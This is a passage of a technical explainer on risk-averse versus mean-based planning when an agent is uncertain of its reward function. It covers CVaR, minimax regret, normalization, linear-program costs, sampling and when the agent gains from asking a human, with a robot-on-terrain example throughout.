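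In a preliminary comparison, the training feature counts worked best as the zero. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues attribute this to the similarity between their training and test maps, where the robot could usually find a route much like those it knew despite the new type of cell. They expect the best choice to vary with the situation. The robot's example suggests that these counts also help because the candidates agree about familiar features, which the evidence covers, so a zero built from them confines the disagreement to unfamiliar terrain. Taking the worst case separately at each step produced an even larger gain in the same comparison. This works better with few samples because no single sample has to contain the worst value for every type of cell.

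### Regret against a demonstrator and against the best plan

When the agent learns from demonstrations, the demonstrator's own behaviour is an obvious reference. Brown and colleagues offer this as one form of their method, Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning (BROIL). For each sampled reward function R, the planner scores a policy by

ρ(π, R) − ρ(π_E, R)

where π_E is the demonstrator's policy, and then applies the mixture of mean and CVaR to these margins. In practice it has only a few demonstrations, so it estimates the demonstrator's return from the average feature counts in them. Brown and colleagues call this baseline regret, though a higher score is better.

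Using the demonstrator as the reference makes imitation the default. Reward functions that penalize places the demonstrator never visited become the main source of risk, because under them the agent can do much worse than the demonstrator. In one small gridworld, the most cautious policy avoided such places completely with the demonstrator as reference, but cut through one when it used raw returns. The approach assumes that the demonstrator is a good fallback. If she drove over the terrain believing it was harmless, the robot's default would be Short.

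Regret in the stricter sense compares a plan with the best plan for each reward function instead of with one fixed plan. Regan and Boutilier (2012), in *Regret-based Reward Elicitation for Markov Decision Processes*, choose the policy whose largest regret is smallest, a rule called minimax regret that Savage had suggested but not endorsed. In symbols, the rule finds

min over π of max over r of [ max over π′ of ρ(π′, r) − ρ(π, r) ]

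A constant added to r raises both terms inside the brackets, so it cancels. For the robot, the best available returns are 10, 6 and 5.

| Plan | Regret, R1 | Regret, R2 | Regret, R3 | Maximum regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 0 | 0 | 25 | 25 |
| Long | 5 | 1 | 0 | 5 |
| Stay | 10 | 6 | 5 | 10 |

Long has the smallest maximum regret, with or without the bonus of 30. Regan and Boutilier argue for minimax regret because it penalizes a policy under a reward function only if some other policy would do better under that same function. Worst-case planning instead concentrates on reward functions under which every plan does badly, even where the choice of plan makes little difference. Minimax regret also guarantees that if the chosen policy's maximum regret is 5, no other policy can be more than 5 better, whichever candidate reward function is correct.

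Minimax regret also handles the pot of gold much better than worst-case planning does. When Short returned 4 or 100 and Long returned a certain 5, worst-case planning chose Long. Minimax regret chooses Short, because Short's maximum regret is 1 and Long's is 95.

Regan and Boutilier compared minimax-regret and worst-case planning on 20 random decision processes with 10 states and 5 actions. The planner knew only an upper and a lower bound on each reward. It asked questions to narrow these bounds and computed a new policy after every answer. Minimax-regret policies came much closer than worst-case policies to the best return under the true reward function. After the earliest questions, the leading regret-based version also had the better worst-case return, but Regan and Boutilier attribute that to its more useful questions, so this result is weak evidence about the decision rule itself.

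The rule has its own drawbacks. Like worst-case planning, it ignores how probable each reward function is. It can also favor a gamble. If the robot may randomize, it achieves the smallest maximum regret, about 4.2, by taking Short with probability 1/6. A designer who wanted protection from ruin would probably not want the robot to gamble.

Minimax regret also makes the zero depend on the other available options. Suppose the robot must commit to one route, and we add a tunnel that returns 32 under R1 and −100 under R2 and R3. The tunnel's maximum regret is 106, so the robot won't use it. But adding it raises Long's regret under R1 to 27, while Short's maximum stays at 25, so the robot switches from Long to Short. A fixed reference plan avoids this problem because its return doesn't depend on the other options.

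Using regret doesn't determine the scale of the rewards either. If R3's returns were a tenth as large, Short's maximum regret would fall to 2.5, the lowest of any option.

### Ways to fix the scale

The simplest method uses a second agreed point. If Stay returns 0 and Long returns 5 under every reward function, both the zero and the unit are fixed, and doubling R3 would show up as a return of 10 for Long. The robot's original table does this implicitly, because its three reward functions agree about the goal and about ordinary ground. This assumes that a trip over ordinary ground is worth the same amount whichever reward function is correct.

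Philosophers who study moral uncertainty face the same problem, with moral theories in place of reward functions, and have found that such anchors can determine the decision. *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons* considers a person unsure whether to maximize total or average wellbeing. If she assumes that the two theories agree about worlds with a single inhabitant, the stakes in a world of billions are so much larger under the total view that it determines almost all her decisions, even if she thinks it improbable. The average view does so instead if she assumes that they agree about worlds with 10¹⁰⁰ people.

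The paper instead proposes scaling each theory by a statistic of its own values, so that equally probable theories have an "equal say". Range normalization makes the gap between the best and worst options the same for every theory. The paper rejects this method because it gives too much influence to theories that sort all options into two groups. In its example, a woman is 99% confident in a form of utilitarianism with very distant upper and lower limits on value, and 1% confident that lying is absolutely wrong. Range normalization gives one lie the same weight as the whole distance between those limits, so she must not lie to a murderer even to save her family. The paper tentatively favors variance normalization, which gives each theory's values the same spread around their average.

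For the robot, both methods divide each column by a measure of its spread and then take the mean. Doubling R3 no longer has any effect, because its spread doubles too, but the result is less cautious than before.

| Scale | Spread of R1, R2, R3 | Robot takes Long if R3's probability is above |
|---|---|---|
| Original table | not used | 0.13 |
| Range | 10, 6, 25 | 0.28 |
| Variance (standard deviations) | 4.1, 2.6, 10.8 | 0.29 |

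R3 has the widest spread because ruin is so bad under it, so normalization shrinks R3 the most. Giving each candidate equal influence is a poor principle for a robot whose candidates differ mainly in how much is at stake, because it discards most of the information that one of them describes a catastrophe. The principle may still be fair to moral theories that have no common unit.

The outcome also depends on which decisions are used to measure the spread. If the robot normalizes within each decision and has only two options, every reward function's preference has the same size, and the choice becomes a vote weighted by probability. Such votes can produce cycles, in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. The paper therefore recommends normalizing over all the decisions that an agent might face. Suppose that in 99 decisions out of 100 the robot's candidate reward functions agree and spread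 the plans as widely as R1 does here. The three scales are then nearly equal, and the threshold for R3 returns to about 0.13. Normalizing this way allows a rare decision to have high stakes, but it requires a probability for each possible decision.

Ecoffet and Lehman (2020), in *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty*, adapted variance normalization to agents that act over many steps. For each theory, their agent computes the variance of expected future value across the actions available in a state, averages this variance over the states it visits, and divides the theory's values by the square root of that average. The states it visits depend on its policy, and its policy depends on these scales, so the calculation has to converge. It did in their experiments, but they also constructed a decision process in which it can't.

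In gridworld versions of the trolley problem, the agent could divert a runaway trolley from several people towards one. With variance normalization, it diverted the trolley more readily as the number of people at risk grew. But adding a "doomsday" action that was never best under either theory made it divert the trolley less often, because doomsday widened the spread of the utilitarian values, which reduced their influence on the choice among the remaining options.

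Adding an irrelevant option can also change the robot's choice. Suppose the robot has a self-destruct button that returns −100 under R1 and R2 and −25 under R3, which is worse than every other plan under all three. Variance normalization over the four plans then shrinks R1 and R2 so much that the robot switches from Short to Long. No choice of statistic removes this problem entirely. *Intertheoretic utility comparison*, an online post on the same subject, notes that a normalization can avoid all dependence on irrelevant options only if a single theory determines the outcome or if it sometimes picks an option that is worse than another under every theory.

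Ecoffet and Lehman also tried an auction-like system in which each theory has a fixed budget of votes, so no common scale is needed. The added doomsday action didn't affect this system. But in a single decision between two theories, the more probable one always determined the choice, even if the options differed little by that theory's measure. Under that rule, the robot would cross the terrain unless the probability of ruin exceeded one half.

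Ecoffet and Lehman also mention asking people what an agent should do in various uncertain situations and inferring the scale from their answers. The engineer could say how likely ruin would have to be before she wanted the robot to go around. An answer of 13% would confirm the original table. An answer of 5% would mean that R3 should count about 2.8 times as much, if she judges by averages. If she is risk-averse, the 5% reflects her caution, and we can't tell from her answer alone whether the cause is her caution or the scale.

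## What each costs to compute

Once the candidate reward functions share a zero point and a unit, the agent still has to find the best policy, and there are usually too many policies to compare one by one. A gridworld with 3,600 cells and four actions, for example, has 4³⁶⁰⁰ deterministic policies. Mean planning avoids comparing them individually by solving one ordinary decision problem with the posterior mean as the reward. Some forms of risk-averse planning need only a larger version of the same calculation, while others are intractable.

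### Mean planning as a linear program

A linear program maximizes a weighted sum of variables subject to linear equations and inequalities, and standard software can solve very large ones. For mean planning the variables are the occupancies u(s, a), and the program is

maximize Σ r̄(s, a) u(s, a), summed over all pairs of state and action

subject to Σₐ u(s, a) = p₀(s) + γ Σ P(s | s′, a′) u(s′, a′) for every state s

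and u(s, a) ≥ 0 for every pair.

Here r̄ is the posterior mean reward, p₀(s) is the probability of starting in s, and P(s | s′, a′) is the probability that action a′ in state s′ leads to s. The left side of the equation is the discounted number of visits to s. The right side splits these visits into those where the agent starts in s and those where it arrives from a previous state. Arriving takes one step, so the second term has a factor of γ. Any non-negative numbers that satisfy these equations are the occupancies of some policy.

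The program has one variable for each state and action and one equation for each state, however many reward functions went into r̄.

### The program with N reward functions

Brown and colleagues extend the program to the mixture of mean and CVaR. Let r₁ to r_N be the sampled reward functions and p₁ to p_N their probabilities, usually 1/N each. Write ρᵢ for the policy's return under rᵢ, which is the sum of u(s, a) rᵢ(s, a) and therefore linear in the occupancies. The program becomes

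maximize λ Σ pᵢ ρᵢ + (1 − λ) [ σ − Σ pᵢ zᵢ / (1 − α) ]

subject to zᵢ ≥ σ − ρᵢ and zᵢ ≥ 0 for every i,

along with the same conditions on u as before. The first term is the mean return. In the square brackets, σ is the trial threshold from the definition of CVaR, and zᵢ is the amount by which the return under rᵢ falls short of it. For Short at α = 0.9 with σ = 6, the shortfalls are 0, 0 and 26. The objective subtracts the shortfalls, so the solver makes each zᵢ as small as its two constraints allow, which is the larger of 0 and σ − ρᵢ. It chooses the occupancies and σ together, so it finds the policy and its CVaR in one calculation.

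The only new decision is σ, because the zᵢ merely express "the larger of 0 and σ − ρᵢ" in linear form. (The appendix of the paper prints the z term with a plus sign. Anyone who copies that version will get a program that rewards shortfalls without limit.)

The factory problem has four states and two actions, so mean planning needs 8 variables and 4 equations. With 2,000 sampled reward functions, the cautious program has 2,009 variables and 2,000 additional inequalities, but the running time still grows only polynomially. Brown and colleagues solved a gridworld of 3,600 states in an average of 119 seconds on a laptop. They mention that an earlier method, which optimized CVaR over chance events with a known reward function, took two hours on a gridworld of similar size. The two times are only roughly comparable, but it makes sense that planning under reward uncertainty is faster, because reward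 uncertainty does not affect the occupancies and the difficult part of the problem stays linear.

The 119 seconds don't include the time to infer the posterior. For their study with demonstrations, Brown and colleagues sampled it with a method that solves a decision problem for every candidate it considers, and they discarded the first 500 samples. The 2,000 samples they kept therefore required at least 2,500 solutions, so inference may well take more computation than planning. A mean planner also needs this inference, unless it estimates the mean reward directly, as the neural network in *Supervised Reward Inference* does. A risk-averse planner can't avoid inference this way because it also needs the spread of the posterior.

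### Which measures stay tractable

| Measure, over N sampled reward functions | What the planner has to solve |
|---|---|
| Mean | One ordinary decision problem |
| Worst case | A linear program with 1 more variable and N more inequalities |
| CVaR, alone or mixed with the mean | A linear program with N + 1 more variables and N more inequalities |
| Entropic risk | A convex program, harder than a linear one but still tractable |
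| Maximum regret | N ordinary decision problems, then a program like the one for the worst case |
| Value at risk | An NP-hard problem |

Delage and Mannor (2010) showed in *Percentile Optimization for Markov Decision Processes with Parameter Uncertainty* that optimizing value at risk is NP-hard. This means that a fast method for it would also give fast methods for a large family of problems for which nobody has found one. Brown and colleagues give this hardness as one reason for rejecting value at risk.

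Value at risk is hard to optimize because the planner must choose which samples to ignore. With 2,000 sampled reward functions and α = 0.99, it ignores the 20 that give the worst returns and maximizes the lowest return among the rest. If those 20 are fixed in advance, a linear program can find the best policy. But there are about 4 × 10⁴⁷ ways to pick them, and the best choice depends on the policy. CVaR avoids this search because it counts every return in the tail.

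The problem is hard in general, but Delage and Mannor describe tractable methods for a percentile criterion in *Percentile Optimization in Uncertain Markov Decision Processes with Application to Efficient Exploration*. If the rewards have a joint normal distribution, for example, every policy's return is also normally distributed, and its value at risk at α = 0.99 is the mean minus 2.33 standard deviations. A convex program can maximize this value. *Optimizing Percentile Criterion Using Robust MDPs* (2019) instead solves worst-case problems to compute policies that achieve good returns with high confidence.

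Minimax regret is harder to compute than the table suggests if the candidate reward functions form a continuous range instead of a finite list. Suppose the planner knows only an upper and a lower bound for each of 50 rewards. Worst-case planning is simple here because occupancies are never negative, so setting every reward to its lower bound gives the lowest return. The planner then solves one ordinary decision problem. But a plan's regret also depends on the best alternative, which changes with the reward function. The largest regret always occurs at some combination of upper and lower bounds, but there are 2⁵⁰ such combinations, about a quadrillion. Minimax regret is NP-hard in this general form, even though only the rewards are uncertain.

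Mean planning also becomes hard if the candidates differ in their dynamics as well as their rewards. Steimle (2021), in *Decomposition methods for solving Markov decision processes with multiple models*, notes that maximizing a weighted average over several models is NP-hard, and that exact methods had solved only small problems. The computational case for the mean is therefore strongest when the agent knows its environment's dynamics.

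### Why a cautious plan may toss a coin

In the earlier example, plans A and B have returns of (10, 0) and (0, 10) under two reward functions, so each has a worst case of 0. An agent that takes A with probability x and B otherwise has expected returns of 10x and 10(1 − x). The smaller of these is highest when x = 1/2, where both equal 5, so the policy with the best worst case chooses between A and B by a fair coin toss.

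A mean planner never needs to randomize because its objective is linear. The feasible occupancies form a polytope whose corners are the deterministic policies, and a linear objective always reaches its maximum at a corner. A worst-case planner maximizes the minimum of several linear functions, which can peak between corners where two of the functions cross, so its best policy may be randomized. The same is true of CVaR. Randomizing doesn't always help, though. Mixing any amount of Short into Long lowers the robot's return under R3, so the worst-case planner chooses Long.

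The 5 is an average over the coin flip. On any single run, the agent carries out either A or B and gets 10 or 0. If the two reward functions are equally likely, A alone also yields 10 or 0 with equal probability, so the coin doesn't change the distribution of results for a single run. It improves the score only because the objective averages over the coin, as it would over randomness in the environment, before taking the worst case.

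Randomizing helps over many runs. In 1,000 runs, an agent that tosses a new coin each time will collect about 5,000 whichever reward function is right, while one that always takes A will collect 10,000 or nothing. An agent could get the same protection by alternating between A and B. But a randomized policy offers only nominal safety to a robot that makes one trip over possibly ruinous ground. The robot may also abandon the policy if it plans again after the coin comes up A. It would then prefer another toss, because the worst-case expected reward is 5 for a toss and 0 for A.

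A designer could require a deterministic policy, which is easier to predict, but this can make the planning problem much harder to solve. Wu, Demeulemeester and Matuschke (2024) study a model in which only a limited number of states can have rewards or transition probabilities that differ from the planner's estimates. Earlier work showed how to compute the best randomized policy efficiently when only rewards are uncertain. Wu and colleagues found that computing the best deterministic policy is NP-hard, even if only one reward, at a state where the task ends, can differ from its estimate.

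### One minimum for the trip or one for each step

The worst-case planner in inverse reward design has to decide how often to take the minimum. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tried two versions. In the first, the planner adds up a trajectory's reward under each sampled reward function and takes the lowest total. In the second, it takes the lowest reward separately at each step and adds those up:

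whole trajectory: the minimum over i of Σₜ rᵢ(sₜ)

each step: Σₜ of the minimum over i of rᵢ(sₜ)

The two agree on the robot's table because R3 gives the lowest reward to both stretches of unfamiliar terrain, so Short scores −20 either way. They can differ when no single candidate is worst for every stretch. Suppose a route to the goal crosses one stretch of gravel and one of sand. One reward function gives gravel −10 and sand −1, and the other gives gravel −1 and sand −10. The whole trip returns 12 − 11 = 1 under both, so a planner that takes one minimum over the whole trip makes the trip. A planner that takes a minimum at each step counts −10 twice, gets 12 − 20 = −8 and stays where it is, even though neither reward function gives −10 to both gravel and sand.

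Taking the minimum at each step is easier to compute, because it produces one reward function that an ordinary planner can maximize, just as it would the mean. If the minimum is taken once over the whole trajectory, the reward at a step depends on what happens at the other steps, so the problem is no longer an ordinary Markov decision process and needs a linear program like the one above. Planning with the mean doesn't require choosing between the two, because averaging the reward at each step and then summing gives the same result as averaging the trajectory's total reward.

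Hadfield-Menell and colleagues suspect that the minimum per step did better in their preliminary comparison because it needs fewer samples. Suppose there are five kinds of unfamiliar ground, each ruinous with an independent probability of 0.1. Among 50 samples, the chance that every kind is ruinous in at least one sample is about 97%, while the chance that at least one sample makes all five ruinous together is about 0.05%. But under the posterior, all five are very unlikely to be ruinous together, so some of the apparent robustness is just extra pessimism, which the Lavaland experiment did not penalize.

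The same method works with milder measures. *Online Bayesian Risk-Averse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) applies CVaR over the posterior at every step of the value calculation. Each pass shrinks the gap between any two sets of estimated values by at least the factor γ, so repeated passes converge to a single answer, as they do in ordinary planning. For the robot at α = 0.6, CVaR per step gives each stretch of unfamiliar terrain −6.25 and Short −0.5, the same as CVaR over the whole trip. The per-step and whole-trip calculations would again differ on the gravel and sand.

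### The factory and the red cells

Brown and colleagues tested their program on two small problems. In the first, the factory problem, replacing parts costs more on average but guards against rare, large losses. There were no demonstrations, so they drew 2,000 reward functions from a prior and set α = 0.99 and γ = 0.95.

At λ = 1, the optimal policy never replaces anything. As λ falls, it starts to replace parts some of the time. At λ = 0, where only CVaR counts, it always replaces them in the oldest state and replaces them with some probability in the second and third. Randomizing makes more sense here than on a single trip because a machine can be replaced many times.

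Each λ yields a mean and a CVaR, and these pairs trace a frontier along which neither value can rise unless the other falls. Brown and colleagues report that giving up a little average return improves CVaR a lot. A manager can see from the curve how much average return they would lose for a given gain in CVaR, which is easier than choosing λ in the abstract. However, the curve's shape depends on the prior, and theirs had a long tail on one side only.

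The second problem is a gridworld with red and white cells of unknown cost and an exit in the bottom right corner. The agent sees one demonstration, which keeps to white cells and never visits the top right. It suggests that red is worse than white but not by how much, so the agent can't tell whether a shortcut through red is worth taking. Brown and colleagues drew 2,000 reward functions from the posterior, set α = 0.95, and compared their policies with two established methods:

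- **Maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning** is neutral towards risk. It matches the demonstrator's average feature counts and otherwise keeps its behaviour as random as possible. Its policy sometimes cut through red and sometimes moved away from the exit.
- **LPAL**, short for linear programming apprenticeship learning, is a worst-case method. It minimizes the largest possible loss relative to the demonstrator over all reward weights of a limited size, including weights that the demonstration contradicts. Its policy always avoided red, but it tried to match the demonstrator's feature counts so exactly that it wandered and didn't always leave quickly.

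The mean policy took the shortcut. The policies that measured risk relative to the demonstrator avoided red when λ was small and went through more of it as λ rose. These policies had better mean and CVaR, both measured relative to the demonstrator, than maximum entropy and LPAL.

This is limited evidence for caution. Brown and colleagues scored all the policies on the posterior that their own program had optimized against, which neither of the other methods uses. The mean policy lies on the same frontier, at the end with the highest average. The comparison therefore shows that a planner gains from using the posterior, and that LPAL loses a lot by ignoring which reward functions are plausible. Neither study measures performance under a true reward function, so we can't tell from them whether caution leaves the factory manager or the robot better off.

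### Learning a cautious policy by trial and error

The linear program needs a finite list of states and known transition probabilities, which a robot arm with continuous joint angles doesn't have. *Policy Gradient Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning* (Javed, Brown and colleagues, 2021) adapts the method to policy gradients, algorithms that repeatedly run a policy and adjust its parameters to raise the probability of actions that turned out well.

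In each round, the agent runs its current policy and scores the recorded trajectories under all N reward functions. This gives an estimate of the policy's return under each one. The best threshold σ always equals one of these N estimates, so the agent tries them all. It then adjusts the policy as if the weight of reward function i were

pᵢ [ λ + (1 − λ) Iᵢ / (1 − α) ]

where Iᵢ is 1 if the policy's return under i is at or below σ, and 0 otherwise. If λ = 1, the weights are the posterior probabilities and the agent is simply learning from the mean reward. For a robot that currently takes Short, with α = 0.6, λ = 0.5 and σ = 6, the weights are 0.3, 0.525 and 0.175, the tilted posterior that an earlier section derived. The difference is that the agent recalculates the tilt as its policy changes.

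Scoring under N reward functions takes more computation but no more trial runs, which often use the most resources. This depends on the dynamics being known, or at least shared. *Bayesian Risk-Sensitive Policy Optimization For MDPs With General Loss Functions* (2025) gives a gradient for CVaR over a posterior on the model's parameters, which requires the policy's value and its gradient for each sampled model. If the models differ in their transitions, the agent can't just rescore one set of trajectories.

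Javed and colleagues first tested whether λ controls caution when the agent is given a prior. In a version of CartPole, a standard task in which a cart balances a pole, the reward was the cart's position multiplied by an unknown number between −1 and 0.2. The left side of the track was better on average but had the worst possible outcomes, and lowering λ reduced average return but improved CVaR. In a navigation task, a grey region gave a bonus of 40 or 50 with a total probability of 0.7, nothing with probability 0.2, and a penalty of 40 or 500 with probability 0.05 each. Entering it was worth 5 on average. (These payoffs follow the paper's text; the printed formula has the opposite sign.) The robot drove straight through the region at high λ, partly avoided it at λ = 0.45 and almost entirely avoided it at low λ.

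In the navigation task, the policy trained with λ = 0, which optimizes only CVaR, had both a lower mean and a lower CVaR than the policy trained with λ = 0.2. Javed and colleagues attribute this to the abrupt switch in Iᵢ between 0 and 1, which can make the updates unstable. They also tried entropic risk, which has no such switch, and got similar results.

The more informative tests used a posterior learned from a few comparisons between demonstrations. Javed and colleagues compared the mixture with learning from the single best-fitting reward function and from the posterior mean. In TrashBot, a robot had to collect trash and stay out of a grey border. In Reacher, a two-jointed arm had to reach a target and might pass through a region that no demonstration had entered.

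| Task and measure | Best-fitting reward | Mean reward | Mean and CVaR mixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| TrashBot, pieces collected | 2.6 | 1.6 | 8.4 |
| TrashBot, steps in grey border | 1.2 | 1.2 | 0.1 |
| Reacher, steps in unknown region | 28.4 | 13.5 | 1.7 |
| Reacher, steps at target | 16.8 | 94.5 | 102.0 |

In the Atari game Boxing, the mixture scored 23.9 (hits landed minus hits taken), while none of the five other methods scored above 1.7. These tests measure how well policies do what the designers actually wanted, so they are better evidence for caution than the factory and red-cell examples.

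These results need some discounting. Javed and colleagues reported the best value of λ for TrashBot and Boxing (0.8 and 0.3), whereas the mean policy is fixed at λ = 1. Results on Reacher varied widely, with standard deviations of 60 to 70 steps at the target, and both Reacher and Boxing used only three training runs.

The TrashBot result may also be due more to learning than to averaging. The mean reward function gave about the same weight to a step in the white area as to a piece of trash. Over an episode of 100 steps, a robot that sits in the white area earns 100, and collecting eight pieces adds only 8. An exact planner would collect them anyway, since doing so loses no reward under that function, but a policy-gradient learner can easily converge on sitting still. Some of the candidates in the tail penalized the white area, so the mixture gave the learner a stronger incentive to collect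 trash.

In Reacher, the weights for the unknown region ranged from −1 to +1 and happened to have a positive average, so the mean policy went through the region. This is the same as the lava problem, and risk-averse planning did help in this case.

### Faster posteriors with weaker tails

By 2026, the main obstacle to larger problems was computing the posterior. Bajgar and colleagues speed up inference by working with the value Q(s, a) of each action instead of its reward. Computing values from rewards requires solving a decision problem, but a reward can be computed from values in one step, as the action's value minus the discounted value of the best action in the next state. They train a neural network to approximate the distribution of these values with bell curves. This let them learn from raw screen images in two Atari games, which they say no earlier Bayesian method had done. With 20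 demonstrations of each game, their agent scored 19.7 in Pong and 701 in Space Invaders, close to the 20.0 and 740 of a strong method that learns no posterior. They report no risk-averse policy for either game.

Bajgar and colleagues' gridworld results suggest that approximating the posterior would harm a risk-averse policy more than a mean-based one. With the slow, accurate posterior, the risk-averse policy's average return was 4.4 points lower than the mean-based policy's, but its return over the worst 10% was 2.2 points higher. With the fast posterior, its average return was 16.8 points lower, and its gain over the worst 10% was 0.7 points, well within the standard errors. They evaluated all four policies on the accurate posterior. They infer that the fast method captures the mean better than the tail. This does little harm to a mean planner, but it leads a risk-averse planner to give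 up average return to guard against the wrong reward functions.

### Twenty samples in the tail

Even with an accurate sampler, estimating CVaR precisely takes many more samples than estimating the mean, because CVaR averages only the tail. At α = 0.99, the tail contains only 20 of 2,000 samples. If a plan's returns are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 10, the standard error is 0.22 for the estimated mean and 1.0 for the estimated CVaR. Making CVaR as precise as the mean would take about 21 times as many samples, or 42,000. Even more are needed if the returns have longer tails, or if the sampler moves in small steps, because neighbouring samples are then similar. The optimizer also searches for a policy that does well on these particular 20 reward functions, so the CVaR it reports will tend to be too high.

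Sampling may miss rare reward functions. The chance that 2,000 independent samples all miss a reward function with probability 0.001 is 0.999²⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.135. If the missed function is the catastrophic one, no choice of α or λ will protect the agent, because the planner can't give extra weight to a function that wasn't sampled. The agent needs about 3,000 samples for a 95% chance of including it at least once.

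Mean planning from samples is affected by the same gap, sometimes more so. Suppose a plan returns 10, except under a reward function with probability 0.001, where it returns −8,000. Its true average is about 2, so a mean planner should prefer Long's certain 5. With 2,000 samples, the estimated average is 10 if the rare reward function never appears and about 6 if it appears once. The planner makes the wrong choice in both cases, which together have a probability of about 0.41. A planner that uses CVaR at α = 0.99 makes the wrong choice only if the rare function never appears, because a single appearance lowers the plan's score to about −390.

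A designer who can specify the catastrophe in advance doesn't need to keep drawing samples until one includes it. The linear program accepts any probabilities pᵢ, so she can add a reward function that penalizes the catastrophe, with a weight of 0.001. She can include it in the mean the same way.

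## When the agent can learn more before acting

A designer can add a catastrophe to the candidates by hand only if she knows which catastrophe to add. A robot that can reach its engineer before setting off can instead ask her about the terrain. Suppose that asking reduces the reward by 1, for the delay and her time, and that her answer reveals which reward function is right. The robot then takes Short under R1 or R2 and Long under R3, for net rewards of 9, 5 and 4 under R1, R2 and R3. The average is 0.6 × 9 + 0.3 × 5 + 0.1 × 4 = 7.3, compared with 5.8 for taking Short without asking.

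A mean planner that fixes today's mean reward function and plans as if it won't change would never ask the engineer. It expects to take Short whatever the engineer says, so it calculates that asking would only lower its return from 5.8 to 4.8. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) points out that replacing a distribution over reward functions with its mean leaves behaviour unchanged only if the agent can't learn more about the reward.

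A mean planner that accounts for what it will learn has to treat its beliefs as part of the state. Being at the start with probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 is one state, and being there certain of R3 is another. Asking a question moves the robot from the first to the second with probability 0.1. In each state the robot uses the mean reward under its current beliefs, so it still maximizes average return, and it asks even though it is not risk-averse. The online discussion's claim that asking needs no special programming is based on this.

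*Learning to Interactively Learn and Assist* (2019) reports an experiment in which an assistant and a principal both received +1 for each object of a target class that they collected and −1 for any other object. Only the principal knew the target class. Each could see only one cell around it, and the objects lay along the edges of the grid, so the assistant had to follow the principal and watch what it did. Neither received a reward for gathering information. After training, the assistant contributed 1.9 of an average joint reward of 4.7 in ten-step episodes, which suggests that it had learned to find out what the principal wanted.

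The robot may also be able to learn without asking, and a mean planner uses whichever method gives up the least expected reward. Suppose the engineer's reaction when the robot drives onto the first stretch of terrain would also tell it which reward function is right, and that the robot could then step back and take Long without losing any more reward. It would earn 10 under R1, 6 under R2 and −16 + 5 = −11 under R3, an average of 6.7. If asking reduced the reward by 2 instead of 1, the robot would average only 6.3 by asking, so it would drive onto the terrain instead.

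### What an answer is worth to each planner

A free answer raises the robot's average return from 5.8 to 8.3, so a mean planner will sacrifice up to 2.5 of return to get it. This limit equals Short's average regret, because a free and complete answer removes all regret. The table gives the corresponding limit for other planners, assuming the robot does not randomize.

| Planner | Best score without asking | Score with a free answer | Highest price |
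|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 5.8 (Short) | 8.3 | 2.5 |
| Worst case | 5 (Long) | 5 | 0 |
| CVaR, α = 0.9 | 5 (Long) | 5 | 0 |
| CVaR, α = 0.6 | 5 (Long) | 5.75 | 0.75 |
| Mean and CVaR mixed, α = 0.9, λ = 0.5 | 5 (Long) | 6.65 | 1.65 |
| Entropic risk, θ = 0.1 | 5 (Long) | 8.1 | 3.1 |

If asking the engineer deducts 1 point, asking has a worst case of 4, and Long has a worst case of 5. The worst-case planner therefore doesn't ask, and it wouldn't ask however small the deduction was. In the worst case, the engineer says that the terrain is ruinous, and the planner takes Long, as it would have done without asking. The planner ignores the 5 extra points that it could earn if the terrain is harmless. It also wouldn't give up 1 point to find out whether Short leads to a reward of 100.

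Worst-case planners do sometimes ask questions. Suppose plan A returns 10 under one reward function and 0 under another, and plan B does the reverse. Without asking, the planner can guarantee an expected reward of at most 5, by tossing a coin to choose a plan. Learning the true reward function first guarantees 10, so the planner would give up as much as 5 units of reward to learn it. But a worst-case planner has no use for an answer if one plan is already the best response to the least favourable reward function, as Long is here. This is common when there is a safe fallback, and those are also the situations where designers are most likely to want a cautious robot.

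A minimax-regret planner does ask. Asking scores 1 less than the best plan under every reward function, so its maximum regret is 1, compared with 5 for Long.

Under entropic risk with θ = 0.1, the robot is more cautious than a mean planner and will also give up more of its score for the answer. Without an answer, it is cautious enough to take the long route, which scores 5, whereas an answer lets it safely take the short route nine times out of ten. Moderate caution can therefore make an agent more willing to ask, while extreme caution makes it indifferent to the good news it might receive.

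A cautious planner also asks readily when asking is the safest action. *Learning to Be Cautious* (2021) uses tasks of this kind to test policies trained against the worse part of a sample of reward functions. The agent sees an image of a handwritten digit and can name it or ask for help, though in one version help is not always available. An agent that has to name the digit has no safe option comparable to the long route.

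### Which questions are worth asking

The engineer may have time to answer only one yes-or-no question. The robot could choose the question whose answer gives it the most information about the reward function, measured in bits (a question with two equally likely answers yields one bit). The three obvious questions rank quite differently by information than by value.

| Question | Expected information | Gain in average return |
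|---|---|---|
| Is it R1? | 0.97 bits | 2.2 |
| Is it R2? | 0.88 bits | 0 |
| Is it R3? | 0.47 bits | 2.5 |

The question "Is it R3?" yields the least information but is worth as much as learning the true reward function, because Short is the best plan under both R1 and R2. The question "Is it R2?" is worth nothing to a mean planner, because neither answer changes the plan. Short returns 6 if the answer is yes and averages about 5.7 if it is no, which is still better than Long.

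*Information Directed Reward Learning for Reinforcement Learning* (2021) builds a method on this observation. In its example, a robot has four moves in which to collect food. Only two policies could plausibly be the best, and both collect the cherry and leave the pear, so the robot needs to learn only about the apple and the corn. Methods designed to learn the whole reward function equally well would use about as many questions on the pear as on the apple or the corn.

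*Combining Reward Information from Multiple Sources* (2021) adds that questions should be relevant and timely, so that a household robot doesn't ask about the colour of the walls while it is baking a cake. A planner that computes the value of information already avoids irrelevant questions like this one, since the wall colour can't change how it bakes. Until an answer arrives, the agent also has reason to avoid irreversible steps, so that it can still act on the answer. The paper describes the resulting problem as a balance between earning reward, learning about it and keeping options open. Methods that planned for all three then required too much computation for its experiments, which measured learning and the preservation of options separately.

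Planning for future learning takes a lot of computation because there are so many possible beliefs. Researchers often study the problem as an assistance game, in which a human and a robot share a reward function that only the human knows. *AssistanceZero* (2025) notes that earlier work had mostly used about ten or fewer candidate reward functions, and scales the approach to an environment with about 10⁴⁰⁰. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games*, by Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, gives the first provably efficient learning algorithms for a version in which the two players interact repeatedly and the assistant sees only the human's actions.

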